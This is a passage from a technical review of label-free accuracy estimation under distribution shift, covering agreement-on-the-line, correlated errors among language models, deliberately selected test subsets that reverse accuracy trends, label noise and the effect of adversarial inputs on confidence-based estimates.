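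The next table compares the methods on six shifts, using mean absolute errors in points. CIFAR-10.2 is a fresh collection of CIFAR-10-style images.

| Shift | $R^2$ of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | GDE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.996 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 5.4 |
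| Camelyon17 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Camera traps | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

ALine-D had smaller errors than GDE on all six. Baek and colleagues also found that ATC was less accurate for networks that did badly on the target, while ALine-D worked about equally well for good and bad ones. Snapshots saved during a single training run can replace many separately trained networks. They gave average errors of 2.2 points on one CIFAR-10 reproduction and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

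### Where the line fails

The linearity check worked as intended on the tumour slides and the camera-trap photographs, where neither agreement nor accuracy followed a clear line. A weak linear fit can lead to an underestimate as well as an overestimate. On the camera-trap photographs, the fitted agreement line lay below the accuracy line for any network with more than 50% source accuracy, so ALine-S would tend to underestimate the accuracy of those networks.

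It is more dangerous when the agreement line is straight but differs from the accuracy line, because the estimate then passes the check for straightness. CIFAR-10.2 is a mild example. Its agreement line was almost perfectly straight, but its slope was 0.839, compared with 0.768 for the accuracy line. For a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line gives an estimate of 87.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, which is 4 points higher than the 83.6% given by the accuracy line.

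The mismatch is more widespread outside neural networks. Baek and colleagues tested logistic regression, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other families on the foggy images. These models' accuracies all lay on the same line as those of the neural networks. Agreement within these families was often linear too, but its slope and intercept didn't match those of the accuracy line. One likely reason, at least for the linear models, is that repeated training on the same data produces nearly the same classifier. Identical classifiers agree on every input, however accurate they are.

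Fine-tuned foundation models (large networks pre-trained on broad data and then adapted to a task) can have the same problem. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) trains sets of linear classifiers on the frozen features of CLIP, a network pre-trained on captioned pictures. The classifiers in each set differed in one respect, either their random starting weights, the order of the training examples, or which 10% of the examples they saw. Agreement followed a clear line in every case, but that line matched the accuracy line only when the starting weights varied.

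With the other two kinds of variation, the agreement line lay close to the diagonal, so pairs agreed almost as often on the target as on the source. On the diagonal, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and ALine-S returns the source accuracy. For the hospital with the tumour slides, that would be the developers' 93.2%. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's average error relative to the true accuracy was 14.6% with random starting weights, 37.0% with different data orders and 35.9% with different subsets. The errors differed less for fine-tuned language models judging whether one sentence follows from another. They were 11.7%, 15.4% and 15.5%, in the same order.

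Networks trained from scratch for tens or hundreds of epochs didn't show this sensitivity. Light fine-tuning presumably leaves the classifiers so close to their common starting point that they make the same mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Using several foundation models with different pre-training data also produced matching lines on language tasks. This is less safe for images, where earlier work found that such models can have the same source accuracy but different target accuracy.

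### What theory says about shared randomness

*Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (Lee, Moniri and colleagues, 2023) works out when the line should exist in a simplified setting. The models are two-layer networks that predict a number. The first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the second. Disagreement is the mean squared difference between two models' predictions, and varying the width of the first layer traces out the line.

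The answer depends on what the two models share:

- If they have different random weights, disagreement follows an exact line, whether or not they share their training data. This requires more random features than training examples and no regularisation (a penalty on large weights).
- If they share their random weights and differ only in their training data, there is no line.
- With regularisation, the exact lines become approximate. With fewer features than training examples, the lines disappear.

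Even when both lines exist, they have the same slope but can have different intercepts. Writing $D$ for disagreement and $E$ for squared error,

$$D_T = a\,D_S + b_D, \qquad E_T = a\,E_S + b_E .$$

If $b_E - b_D$ is positive, fitting the first line and applying it to source error will underestimate every model's target error by that amount. This can happen with very wide models trained on the same data, because they all converge to the same predictions. Their disagreement falls to zero on both source and target, but their error doesn't.

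The CLIP experiments partly fit this theory. Classifiers that share frozen features but train on different subsets resemble models with shared random weights, and agreement failed to predict accuracy in both cases. But the CLIP classifiers still produced a clear line, though in the wrong place, so the theory doesn't describe them exactly.

When Lee and colleagues also fitted their models to real images, disagreement was linear on corrupted CIFAR-10, a corrupted miniature version of ImageNet and Camelyon17, but error showed no clear linear trend, especially on the last two. They attribute this to a change in the relation between inputs and labels, which can't be detected from disagreement because disagreement is measured without labels. These models would therefore have passed the same check that correctly raised a warning for deep networks on Camelyon17.

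No refinement of the check can guarantee that agreement tracks accuracy, because the same unlabelled data is compatible with different accuracies. The check is useful because the linear trends in agreement and accuracy have tended to hold or fail together for ordinary neural networks on familiar benchmarks. That evidence comes only from past shifts, and a person can also select real examples on which the relation breaks.

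### Restoring the line by adapting the networks

One way to address the natural failures is test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network using the unlabelled target inputs as they arrive. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale internal features using means and variances saved during training. The simplest adaptation replaces the saved means and variances with ones computed on the target inputs. The TENT method also adjusts the layers' parameters to make the network's predictions more confident.

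*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that test-time adaptation often restores the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution results, for both accuracy and agreement. On Camelyon17, the adaptation method TENT raised the $R^2$ of this relationship from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement and from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy. The next table gives average estimation errors, in percentage points, before and after TENT.

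| Shift | ALine-D before | ALine-D after | ATC before | ATC after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 corruptions | 5.9 | 0.8 | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| Camelyon17 | 13.5 | 2.3 | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| ImageNet corruptions | 6.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Camera traps | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 5.4 |

The gains are large on the first two shifts and small or absent on the others. On corrupted ImageNet images, ATC on the unadapted networks was still more accurate than ALine-D after TENT, and replacing only the means and variances left ALine-D slightly worse than before. On Camelyon17, ATC improved almost as much as ALine-D, so restoring the line can't be the whole explanation. TENT also cut the networks' error rate there from 34.1% to 14.4%, which leaves less error to misjudge. (ALine-D's error before adaptation is much larger than the 5.5 points in Baek and colleagues' test, which used a different collection of networks.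 When the line is weak, the result evidently depends a lot on which networks one happens to have.)

A theorem by Miller and colleagues suggests why adaptation helps. Suppose two classes form bell-shaped clouds with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, the matrix that describes a cloud's shape. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has source accuracy

$$A_S = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}}\right).$$

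If the shift only multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the covariance by $\gamma^2$, then $\Phi^{-1}(A_T) = (\alpha/\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S)$ for every $\theta$, so all the classifiers lie on one line. They no longer do if the shift changes the direction of the means or the shape of the covariance, because it then affects some classifiers' accuracy more than others'.

Adaptation seems to reduce complicated shifts to this simple kind. For CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the average cosine similarity between the source and target class means inside the networks rose from 0.69 to 0.99 after the researchers recomputed the normalisation values. The theorem then predicted a slope of 0.751, and the measured slope was 0.758. But the theorem is only about accuracy, so it doesn't explain why agreement should follow the same line.

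The remedy worked less consistently for networks without batch normalisation, and a method that adapts only the final classifier gave an $R^2$ of 0.46 for agreement. The remedy also estimates the accuracy of the adapted network, so a hospital that keeps using the original classifier learns nothing new about that classifier's accuracy.

### Shared mistakes in language models

Multiple-choice tests allow a direct measure of shared mistakes because they record which wrong answer each model picked. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared mistakes on two public leaderboards. The first had answers from 71 models to about 14,000 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. The second leaderboard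 had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate by about 7 percentage points and sharing a base architecture by about 8, with other factors held fixed. The rate was also higher for more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On the smaller leaderboard, the regression gives a rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies. The rate rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and falls to about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate.

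Part of the accuracy effect could come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer count as sharing a mistake. The study covers only models available by early 2025, so it doesn't directly measure how correlated current models' errors are, although the trend suggests that better models would share more errors.

A high rate of identical wrong answers doesn't by itself make GDE too high, because it also matters how often the models are wrong on the same questions. Suppose two models have the same error rate $\varepsilon$, the second is wrong on a fraction $o$ of the questions that the first gets wrong, and they give the same wrong answer on a fraction $r$ of those. Then

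$$\hat A_{GDE} - A_T = \varepsilon\,\big[(1+r)\,o - 1\big].$$

When two models both answer a question wrong and pick among three wrong options by chance, GDE overestimates accuracy if the overlap $o$ between their errors exceeds 75%. If they instead pick the same wrong option $r = 60\%$ of the time, GDE overestimates accuracy once the overlap exceeds 62.5%. At that $r$, with an error rate of 30% and an overlap of 80%, the estimate is 8.4 points too high.

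One pair in the data comes close to the worst case. A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Their overall agreement was even higher, so GDE would put their accuracy at almost 100%, when it was about 78%. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models, so a user who chose them because they came from different companies would have had no warning.

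The same problem affects the common practice of using one language model to grade others. Kim and colleagues used a strong model as the judge, treating its answers as the answer key, and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. Weaker models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with the judge counted as correct, and this inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own developer. Models more accurate than the judge scored too low because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the judge was mistaken. Such a score is an agreement rate, with the same two sources of error as GDE.

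### When a consensus can be wrong

A natural response is to trust agreement only when it is strong. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out when that is justified. They study one model answering the same question about several redrawings of a chart that differ only in style. Their argument treats the answers as independent draws from one distribution, so it would also apply to models drawn at random from a large pool.

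Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer and $\beta$ the probability of the most common wrong one. The errors have diffuseness $L$ if

$$\beta \le \frac{1-p}{L}.$$

Models can agree strongly on a wrong answer only if their errors concentrate on that answer. If the most common answer is wrong, its share is $\beta$, which can't exceed $1/L$, so a consensus above $1/L$ must be right. If the wrong answers always split evenly between two alternatives, then $L = 2$ and any answer with more than half the votes is correct. If they all fall on one alternative, then $L = 1$ and even a unanimous answer can be wrong.

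Khanbayov and Kurban measured this concentration for three open vision-language models, using eight redrawings of each chart. On questions where the majority answer was wrong, the median diffuseness was 1.33 for two of the models and 1.50 for the third. A value of 1.33 would arise, for example, if six redrawings led to one wrong answer and two to another. In 27% to 31% of these cases the diffuseness was exactly 1, at which no level of agreement is high enough. A threshold based on the median would therefore be unsafe. When all eight answers agreed, the models were right about 86% to 92% of the time, so agreement was informative but did not guarantee a correct answer.

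Measuring $L$ requires knowing the correct answers. One proposal is to measure it on generated charts, where the answers are known, and apply the threshold to other data. This works only if errors are as diffuse on the new data as on the generated charts, which is the same kind of assumption as expecting calibration on the source data to hold on the target data.

They also showed that agreement and accuracy can move in opposite directions. They fine-tuned one of the models on its own majority answers for five kinds of chart, then tested it on two other kinds. In all five runs, agreement on the new kinds of chart rose while the accuracy of the majority answer fell by 10 to 27 points. Someone monitoring the training by agreement would have wrongly concluded that the model was improving.

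### Why more models don't help

Adding models reduces the noise in an agreement estimate but does not remove the mistakes the models share. Suppose every model in a large pool correctly answers the same 70% of questions. On each of the other 30%, each model independently has an 80% chance of giving one particular wrong answer and a 20% chance of giving the right one. The average accuracy is $70 + 0.2 \times 30 = 76\%$. Two models agree on all of the easy questions and on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the hard ones, so their expected agreement is 90.4%, and GDE overestimates accuracy by 14.4 points.

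With 200 models, agreement averaged over all 19,900 pairs will be very close to 90.4%. This estimate looks extremely precise but is 14.4 points above the models' actual accuracy of 76%. Majority voting lowers accuracy to 73.1% with three models and to 70% with a very large number, because the tempting wrong answer wins nearly every hard question.

Extra models help if their mistakes differ, for instance because they learned from different data or rely on different features. But Kim and colleagues' results show that a different developer or architecture doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Measuring how much the mistakes differ requires labels, including labels for questions on which the models agree. In this example, about 21% of the answers that two models agree on are wrong, and a reviewer who checks only the disagreements will miss all of them.

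## Can a test set be selected so that the estimate misleads?

Someone who knows the labels can choose real, unaltered inputs on which a label-free estimate is completely wrong. Suppose two models classify 10,000 inputs and give the same wrong answer on 500 of them. If those 500 become the test set, the models never disagree, so GDE estimates an accuracy of 100% when the true accuracy of both models is 0%.

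Checking a single label is enough to expose a set this extreme. Milder selections are harder to notice. Suppose both models are right on 8,600 of the 10,000 inputs, only the first is right on 400, only the second is right on another 400, they give the same wrong answer on 500, and they give different wrong answers on the last 100. Each model is then 90% accurate.

| Inputs kept | Number | GDE | True accuracy | Overestimate |
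|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 10,000 | 91% | 90% | 1 |
| All on which the models agree | 9,100 | 100% | 94.5% | 5.5 |
| Shared mistakes and 4,500 shared right answers | 5,000 | 100% | 90% | 10 |
| Shared mistakes only | 500 | 100% | 0% | 100 |

The selection in the second row doesn't need labels. A team would make it by accident if it discarded inputs as ambiguous whenever two models disagreed. The selection in the third row keeps half of the data and changes the estimate but not the accuracy. Selection can mislead ATC in the same way, by keeping wrong answers above the threshold and dropping right answers below it.

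### Reversing the trend across many models

A selector can mislead GDE about one pair of models just by counting. Misleading a method that relies on a trend across many models is harder, because the selection has to work on models the selector has never seen. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, showed that such a selection can at least reverse accuracy-on-the-line. Their method, OODSelect, searches a labelled target set for a subset on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. *Deconstructing Distributions*, discussed below, had already reversed the trend for small photographs.

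1. Train many models on the source and measure the source accuracy of each.
2. Run them all on $d$ target inputs and fill in a table, with $Z_{ij} = 1$ if model $i$ is right on input $j$ and 0 otherwise.
3. Give each input a weight $s_j$, which is 1 if the subset includes it and 0 if not. For a subset of $n$ inputs, the accuracy of model $i$ is
$$A_{T,i}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d} Z_{ij}\,s_j .$$
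4. Choose the weights that make the correlation between source and target accuracy as low as possible, after a probit transform of both.

There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the search lets the weights take any value between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\operatorname{corr}\big(A_S,\,A_T(s)\big) + \lambda\Big(n - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2 .$$

The second term keeps the subset close to the intended size.

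The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, ranging from older convolutional networks to vision transformers, and from BERT to GPT-2 for text. They used 60% of the models to select the inputs, 20% to choose among the resulting selections, and the remaining 20% to compute the reported correlations.

The next table gives, for each target, the largest subset that they count as clearly inverse, meaning a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The X-ray task is to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, with four public collections as the source and a fifth as the target. Terra Incognita contains camera-trap photographs, VLCS has everyday photographs from several collections, and the PACS target is sketches.

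| Target | Inputs | Correlation, all inputs | Selected inputs | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
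| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The paper reports the X-ray correlations inconsistently. A figure gives +0.86 on all images and −0.60 on the selected 55,000, while the full results give the values in the table. The correlation reverses whichever is right, because it was −0.83 with 50,000 images.

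Salaudeen and colleagues also say that their conclusions hold with rank correlations, which are less sensitive to outliers. That is true for the X-rays and the comments, but not for PACS or for hospital 5, where the rank correlation on the selected inputs is positive. A minority of models with extreme accuracies probably makes the ordinary correlation negative there. The PACS result is also weak because its standard error is 0.17.

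### What the controls rule out

Random subsets kept the positive trend. On the X-rays, their correlation was between 0.84 and 0.86 at every size from 5,000 images up, so taking a subset does not by itself reverse the trend.

Another control used the inputs that the most models got wrong. For small subsets the correlation was usually about zero, because when every model fails on every input there is no variation to correlate. It sometimes fell well below zero, to −0.44 on 7,500 X-rays and −0.51 on 500 slides from hospital 5, so difficulty may account for some of the effect. It can't account for most of it, because OODSelect reached −0.98 with the same number of X-rays, and the hardest 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of +0.84.

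Choosing the target inputs farthest from the source in CLIP's feature space also failed to find the inverse subsets. A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs may therefore miss them.

The researchers also repeated the X-ray experiment with entire architecture families, such as ResNets, used only in the selection or only in the final test. The correlations weakened, but the conclusion held. Models of different designs evidently share some weaknesses, as the language models in the previous section did.

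By contrast, zero-shot vision-language models, which classify images using text descriptions of the classes without training on the source data, showed positive correlations between source and target accuracy on the selected inputs. The weakest correlations were 0.62 for VLCS, 0.78 for PACS, 0.84 for Terra Incognita, 0.94 for the X-rays and 1.00 for Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. Source and target are both unfamiliar to a model that never trained on the source, or both familiar if its pre-training data included these public datasets. The inverse trend therefore depends on both the selected images and training on this source, and we shouldn't expect it for models trained on other data.

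Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If an X-ray's recorded label is wrong, a good model will give the right answer and be marked wrong, while a poor model will often match the label by luck. Such images would show an inverse trend without being among the most misclassified, so the control for difficulty wouldn't catch them. The final test also held out models but not images. It shows that the reversal extends to new models on the same images, but it doesn't test whether new images of the same kind would behave the same way.

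### How most of a dataset can show an inverse trend

A subset containing 77% of a dataset can have a negative trend even when the whole dataset has a strongly positive one. This can happen even if better models do worse on only a small part of the subset. Suppose that a weak and a strong model classify 1,000 images of three kinds.

| Images | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 600 neutral | 80% | 80% |
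| 150 inverse | 70% | 50% |
| 250 ordinary | 60% | 90% |
| All 1,000 | 73.5% | 78% |
| The 750 neutral and inverse | 78% | 74% |

The strong model is more accurate than the weak model on the full set but less accurate on a subset containing three quarters of it, although the weak model does better on only 15% of the images. The neutral images enlarge the subset without changing the direction of the trend. The number of X-rays on which better models do worse could therefore be much smaller than 55,000.

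Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but with a correlation of −0.3 or −0.46, the best model on average could easily rank somewhere in the middle on the subset.

### What an estimate would give on such a subset

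The OODSelect study used labels to choose its subsets and measured correlations between accuracies. It did not run any label-free estimates, and there seems to be no published test of one on these subsets, so what follows is inference.

Take an estimate that applies a fitted line with positive slope $a$ to source accuracy, as agreement-on-the-line does. On the selected subset, suppose the true accuracies follow a line with negative slope $c$:

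$$\Phi^{-1}(\hat A) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S) + b, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(A_T) = c\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S) + e .$$

Subtracting gives the error on the probit scale:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\hat A) - \Phi^{-1}(A_T) = (a-c)\,\Phi^{-1}(A_S) + (b-e).$$

Since $a$ is positive and $c$ is negative, $a-c$ is positive, and the error rises with source accuracy. The estimate ranks the models in reverse order. Whether it is too high for a given model also depends on the intercepts, and if $b$ is low enough, it is too low for every model. Suppose the lines cross at a model with 90% source accuracy, with slopes of 0.8 and −0.5 and $b = -0.5$.

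| Source accuracy | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 57% | 77% | −20 |
| 90% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 95% | 79% | 63% | +16 |

The average error across the three models is close to zero, but people deploy a single model, usually the one with the highest source accuracy. Baek and colleagues recommend this choice when accuracy-on-the-line holds, using agreement to check whether it does. On an inverse subset, this rule would pick the worst model, which also has the largest overestimate.

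These slopes are invented, and real ones can't be calculated from the study's correlations alone, because a correlation doesn't measure how steep a line is. If target accuracy fell from 81% to 79% as source accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, the correlation could be −1 and the reversal would hardly matter. In the example with 1,000 images, the strong model's overall accuracy of 78% would overestimate its accuracy on the subset by only 4 points.

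It is also uncertain whether a line fitted to agreement on the subset itself would keep its positive slope. In a two-class task, two models that are each right with probability $p$ and make mistakes independently agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If accuracy on the subset falls from 90% for the weakest models to 60% for the strongest, agreement falls from 82% between two of the weakest to 52% between two of the strongest. The agreement line would then slope downward too, and a user would see that something was wrong. But if the strongest models have learned the same shortcut and fail on the same inputs, they can agree on every input at 60% accuracy. The slope would then stay positive, and the usual check for a straight line might well pass.

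In this case, whether the agreement line slopes upward therefore depends on shared mistakes. Below 50% accuracy, an upward slope doesn't require them, because with independent mistakes agreement rises from 50% to 58% as accuracy falls from 50% to 30%. On the two-class Camelyon17 subsets, all the models stayed above chance, so an upward line would probably require shared mistakes. If a user fits the line on the whole target and applies it to a subset, the slope will be positive regardless, which leads directly to the reversed ranking.

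AC, DoC and ATC do not use the trend, so whether their estimates would be too high on these subsets depends on how confident the strong models are when they are wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues have released their subsets, so anyone with suitable models could check.

### Inverse trends that nobody selected

An inverse trend can also arise on an entire target set. A small model shows when. Suppose that the true feature gives the right answer 80% of the time on both source and target, and a spurious feature gives it 90% of the time on the source and a fraction $q$ of the time on the target. Each classifier uses the spurious feature on a share $\lambda$ of the inputs and the true feature on the rest, so

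$$A_S = 0.8 + 0.1\,\lambda, \qquad A_T = 0.8 + (q - 0.8)\,\lambda .$$

If $q$ is 85%, the spurious feature is less reliable on the target than on the source, but classifiers that use it more still do better on both. The trend between source and target accuracy turns negative only when $q$ drops below 80%, where the spurious feature becomes less reliable than the true one. The spurious correlation therefore has to weaken enough, but it doesn't have to reverse. At $q = 50\%$, moving from no reliance on the spurious feature to full reliance raises source accuracy from 80% to 90% and lowers target accuracy from 80% to 50%.

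*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives such a condition. The non-causal correlations must either reverse on the target or become weak enough relative to the noise, and benchmarks with such a reversal don't have a strong positive trend. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) follow up in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* with necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features. They find that most of the leading benchmarks they audited still show accuracy-on-the-line, and conclude that these benchmarks omit the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. They suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build better ones.

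If they are right, the track record of label-free estimates looks better than it should, since much of it comes from the same benchmarks. OODSelect complicates the claim slightly, because it found inverse subsets in several of those benchmarks. The harmful cases seem to be present but too rare to affect the overall trend.

The OODSelect researchers also mention another interpretation. If a correlation holds in a large and varied target set, it may not be spurious, and harmful shifts may be rare in the world as well as in the benchmarks. The benchmarks alone can't show whether this is true. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports the researchers' advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy-on-the-line. That advice is sensible for testing whether a method survives a harmful shift, but less useful for estimating how large its error will usually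 be.

### The choice of models can hide the trend

A positive trend doesn't prove that a shift is harmless, either. Suppose all classifiers in the small model above use the spurious feature on 30% of inputs and differ only in how well they have learned the true one. With $q = 50\%$, a classifier that is right 70% of the time when it uses the true feature has 76% source accuracy and 64% target accuracy. For one that is right 85% of the time, source accuracy is 86.5% and target accuracy is 74.5%. The classifier with higher source accuracy also has higher target accuracy, even though the spurious feature is worthless on the target.

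Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed inverse trends between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance because they looked at too narrow a range of models. On Camelyon17, they took ten networks that differed in their pre-training seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten different seeds for between one and ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave 1,000 classifiers. They also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty that pushed the members of each set to respond to different features.

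For nearly all of the ten networks, longer training raised source accuracy and lowered accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern was hard to see because the source accuracies fell in a narrow range. The penalised classifiers covered a much wider range and made it obvious. With them included, some plots also showed target accuracy rising with source accuracy before it fell. When the researchers kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line and the inverse pattern was no longer visible.

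This matters for agreement-on-the-line because its users choose which models to include. A collection of fully trained networks may show no inverse trend even when snapshots from a single training run would.

Teney and colleagues found inverse trends on four of five further datasets. The four include Waterbirds, where the result is expected because the test data reverse the link between bird and background, and a set of research-paper abstracts from different periods, which nobody designed to mislead a classifier. They also prove that, in a linear regression, adding a spurious feature lowers the source error and raises the target error if the feature changes enough. Among earlier cases, they list CIFAR-10-NEG, a selected subset of small photographs that *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) introduced. But they say it is difficult to estimate how common inverse trends are, and five datasets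 chosen for this purpose can't be used to calculate a rate.

### Wrong labels in the training data

Label noise can also produce an inverse trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained networks on digits whose colour was correlated with the label, and randomly changed a fraction of the training labels. The networks fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Source and target accuracy rose together with no noise or 15% noise, but with 20% or 25% noise, target accuracy fell as source accuracy rose.

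They repeated this with more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the type of building or site. With noisy labels, the trend was inverse among models that fitted the training data exactly and positive among those that did not. Without label noise, the trend was positive. So in these experiments the spurious correlation alone was not enough to invert the trend.

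The explanation involves nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. To reproduce a wrong label, a network has to distinguish that example from similar, correctly labelled ones, and it can use nuisance features to do so. The weights it puts on these features do little harm on the source, but become harmful when a shift moves many of the features together in a direction the weights are sensitive to.

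For example, suppose that a linear classifier puts a weight of 0.1 on each of $k$ nuisance features, and that the shift lowers each feature by 0.5 on average, with an independent standard deviation of 1. The score of every input then falls by $0.05k$ on average, with a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{k}$. An input that scored 2, on the correct side of zero, crosses to the wrong side with a probability of 7% if $k = 25$, 50% if $k = 40$ and 99.9% if $k = 100$. Sanyal and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. It requires the weights to be large enough, the shift to be aligned against them, and the original scores to be fairly small. (The same shift moves inputs of the other class further onto their correct side, so with balanced classes it would take accuracy toward 50% and not toward zero.)

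More training data doesn't necessarily help. A larger dataset with the same noise rate contains more wrong labels, and in the linear simulations the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them. As the dataset grew, source accuracy rose and target accuracy fell.

### Would a selected set ever occur in practice?

One objection to OODSelect is that no hospital will receive the 55,000 X-rays that an optimiser chose using the labels and the results of hundreds of models. The random subsets support this objection, since none of the larger ones came close to an inverse trend. The reversal also disappears quickly as the subset grows. On the X-rays, the correlation was about zero at 60,000 images and back to +0.46 at 65,000, so a natural target would have to leave out most of the images that OODSelect left out to show the reversal.

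A test set could make the estimate misleading if the selected images have something in common. In Terra Incognita, for example, the selected photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded ones included centred bobcats in daylight. A camera that operates mainly at night would produce much the same selection without an optimiser. Among the X-rays, 68% of the selected set had a category of pleural conditions (those affecting the lining of the lung), compared with 61% overall. The selected set also differed significantly in sex, race and the presence of support devices, which include chest drains.

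The evidence that the subsets are coherent is otherwise fairly thin. With tens of thousands of images, even small differences are statistically significant. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict, but that only shows the search keeps selecting the same images. When the researchers had language and vision models describe what set the selected images apart, one description for VLCS, a collection of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers call this method inconsistent. The evidence better supports the conference abstract's claim that the positive trend "can be" an artefact of aggregation than another version's claim that it "is often" one.

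Deliberate selection is a more serious possibility when someone gains from a high estimate. A vendor that has labels for several sites could offer the site where the estimate looks best. Guarantees don't automatically cover this case. Rosenfeld and Garg's conservative bound, for example, relies on the assumption that nobody has chosen the labels against the classifier.

The objection is also weaker for inputs that arrive mixed with others. In the example with 1,000 images, an estimate of 78% for the strong model would be exactly right for the whole set but 28 points too high for the 150 images on which its accuracy is 50%.

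## What do adversarial inputs do to the estimates?

Adversarial inputs can push most label-free accuracy estimates close to 100% on data that the classifier gets almost entirely wrong. An attack changes each image slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, to increase the classifier's loss as much as possible. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.

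Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, works in small steps. Each step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, then trims any change larger than a limit $\varepsilon$, the size of the attack. PGD continues after the prediction becomes wrong, because the loss can still rise.

A linear classifier shows how this affects confidence. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose there are two classes, the classifier's score is the log-odds of the true class, and each weight has size 0.0026 per brightness level. If the attack moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ levels in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by $3{,}072 \times 0.0026\,\varepsilon$, or about $8\varepsilon$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by only $0.14\,\varepsilon$. For an image with an original score of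 4, the attack has the following effect.

| Size of attack | Score | Probability of true class | Loss | Confidence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.02 | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.13 | 88.1% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.75 | −2 | 11.9% | 2.1 | 88.1% |
| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | 4.0 | 98.2% |

The loss rises with each row of the table. Confidence falls until the image reaches the decision boundary, then rises as the classifier assigns more probability to the wrong class, returning to its initial value at size 1.

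Real networks behave similarly. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, by Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), shows a photograph of a Samoyed that a network classified correctly with 40.1% confidence. After an attack, the network gave it the wrong label with 76% confidence. In a 20-step attack described in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a normally trained model typically failed at the first step, which left 19 more steps to raise its confidence in the wrong label.

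Some attacks instead are designed to make the smallest change that causes a mistake, so they leave the image just across the decision boundary. With two classes, confidence there is about 50%, so AC would be about 50 points too high if every prediction were wrong. ATC would correctly estimate zero accuracy if its confidence threshold were above 50%.

### The stress test

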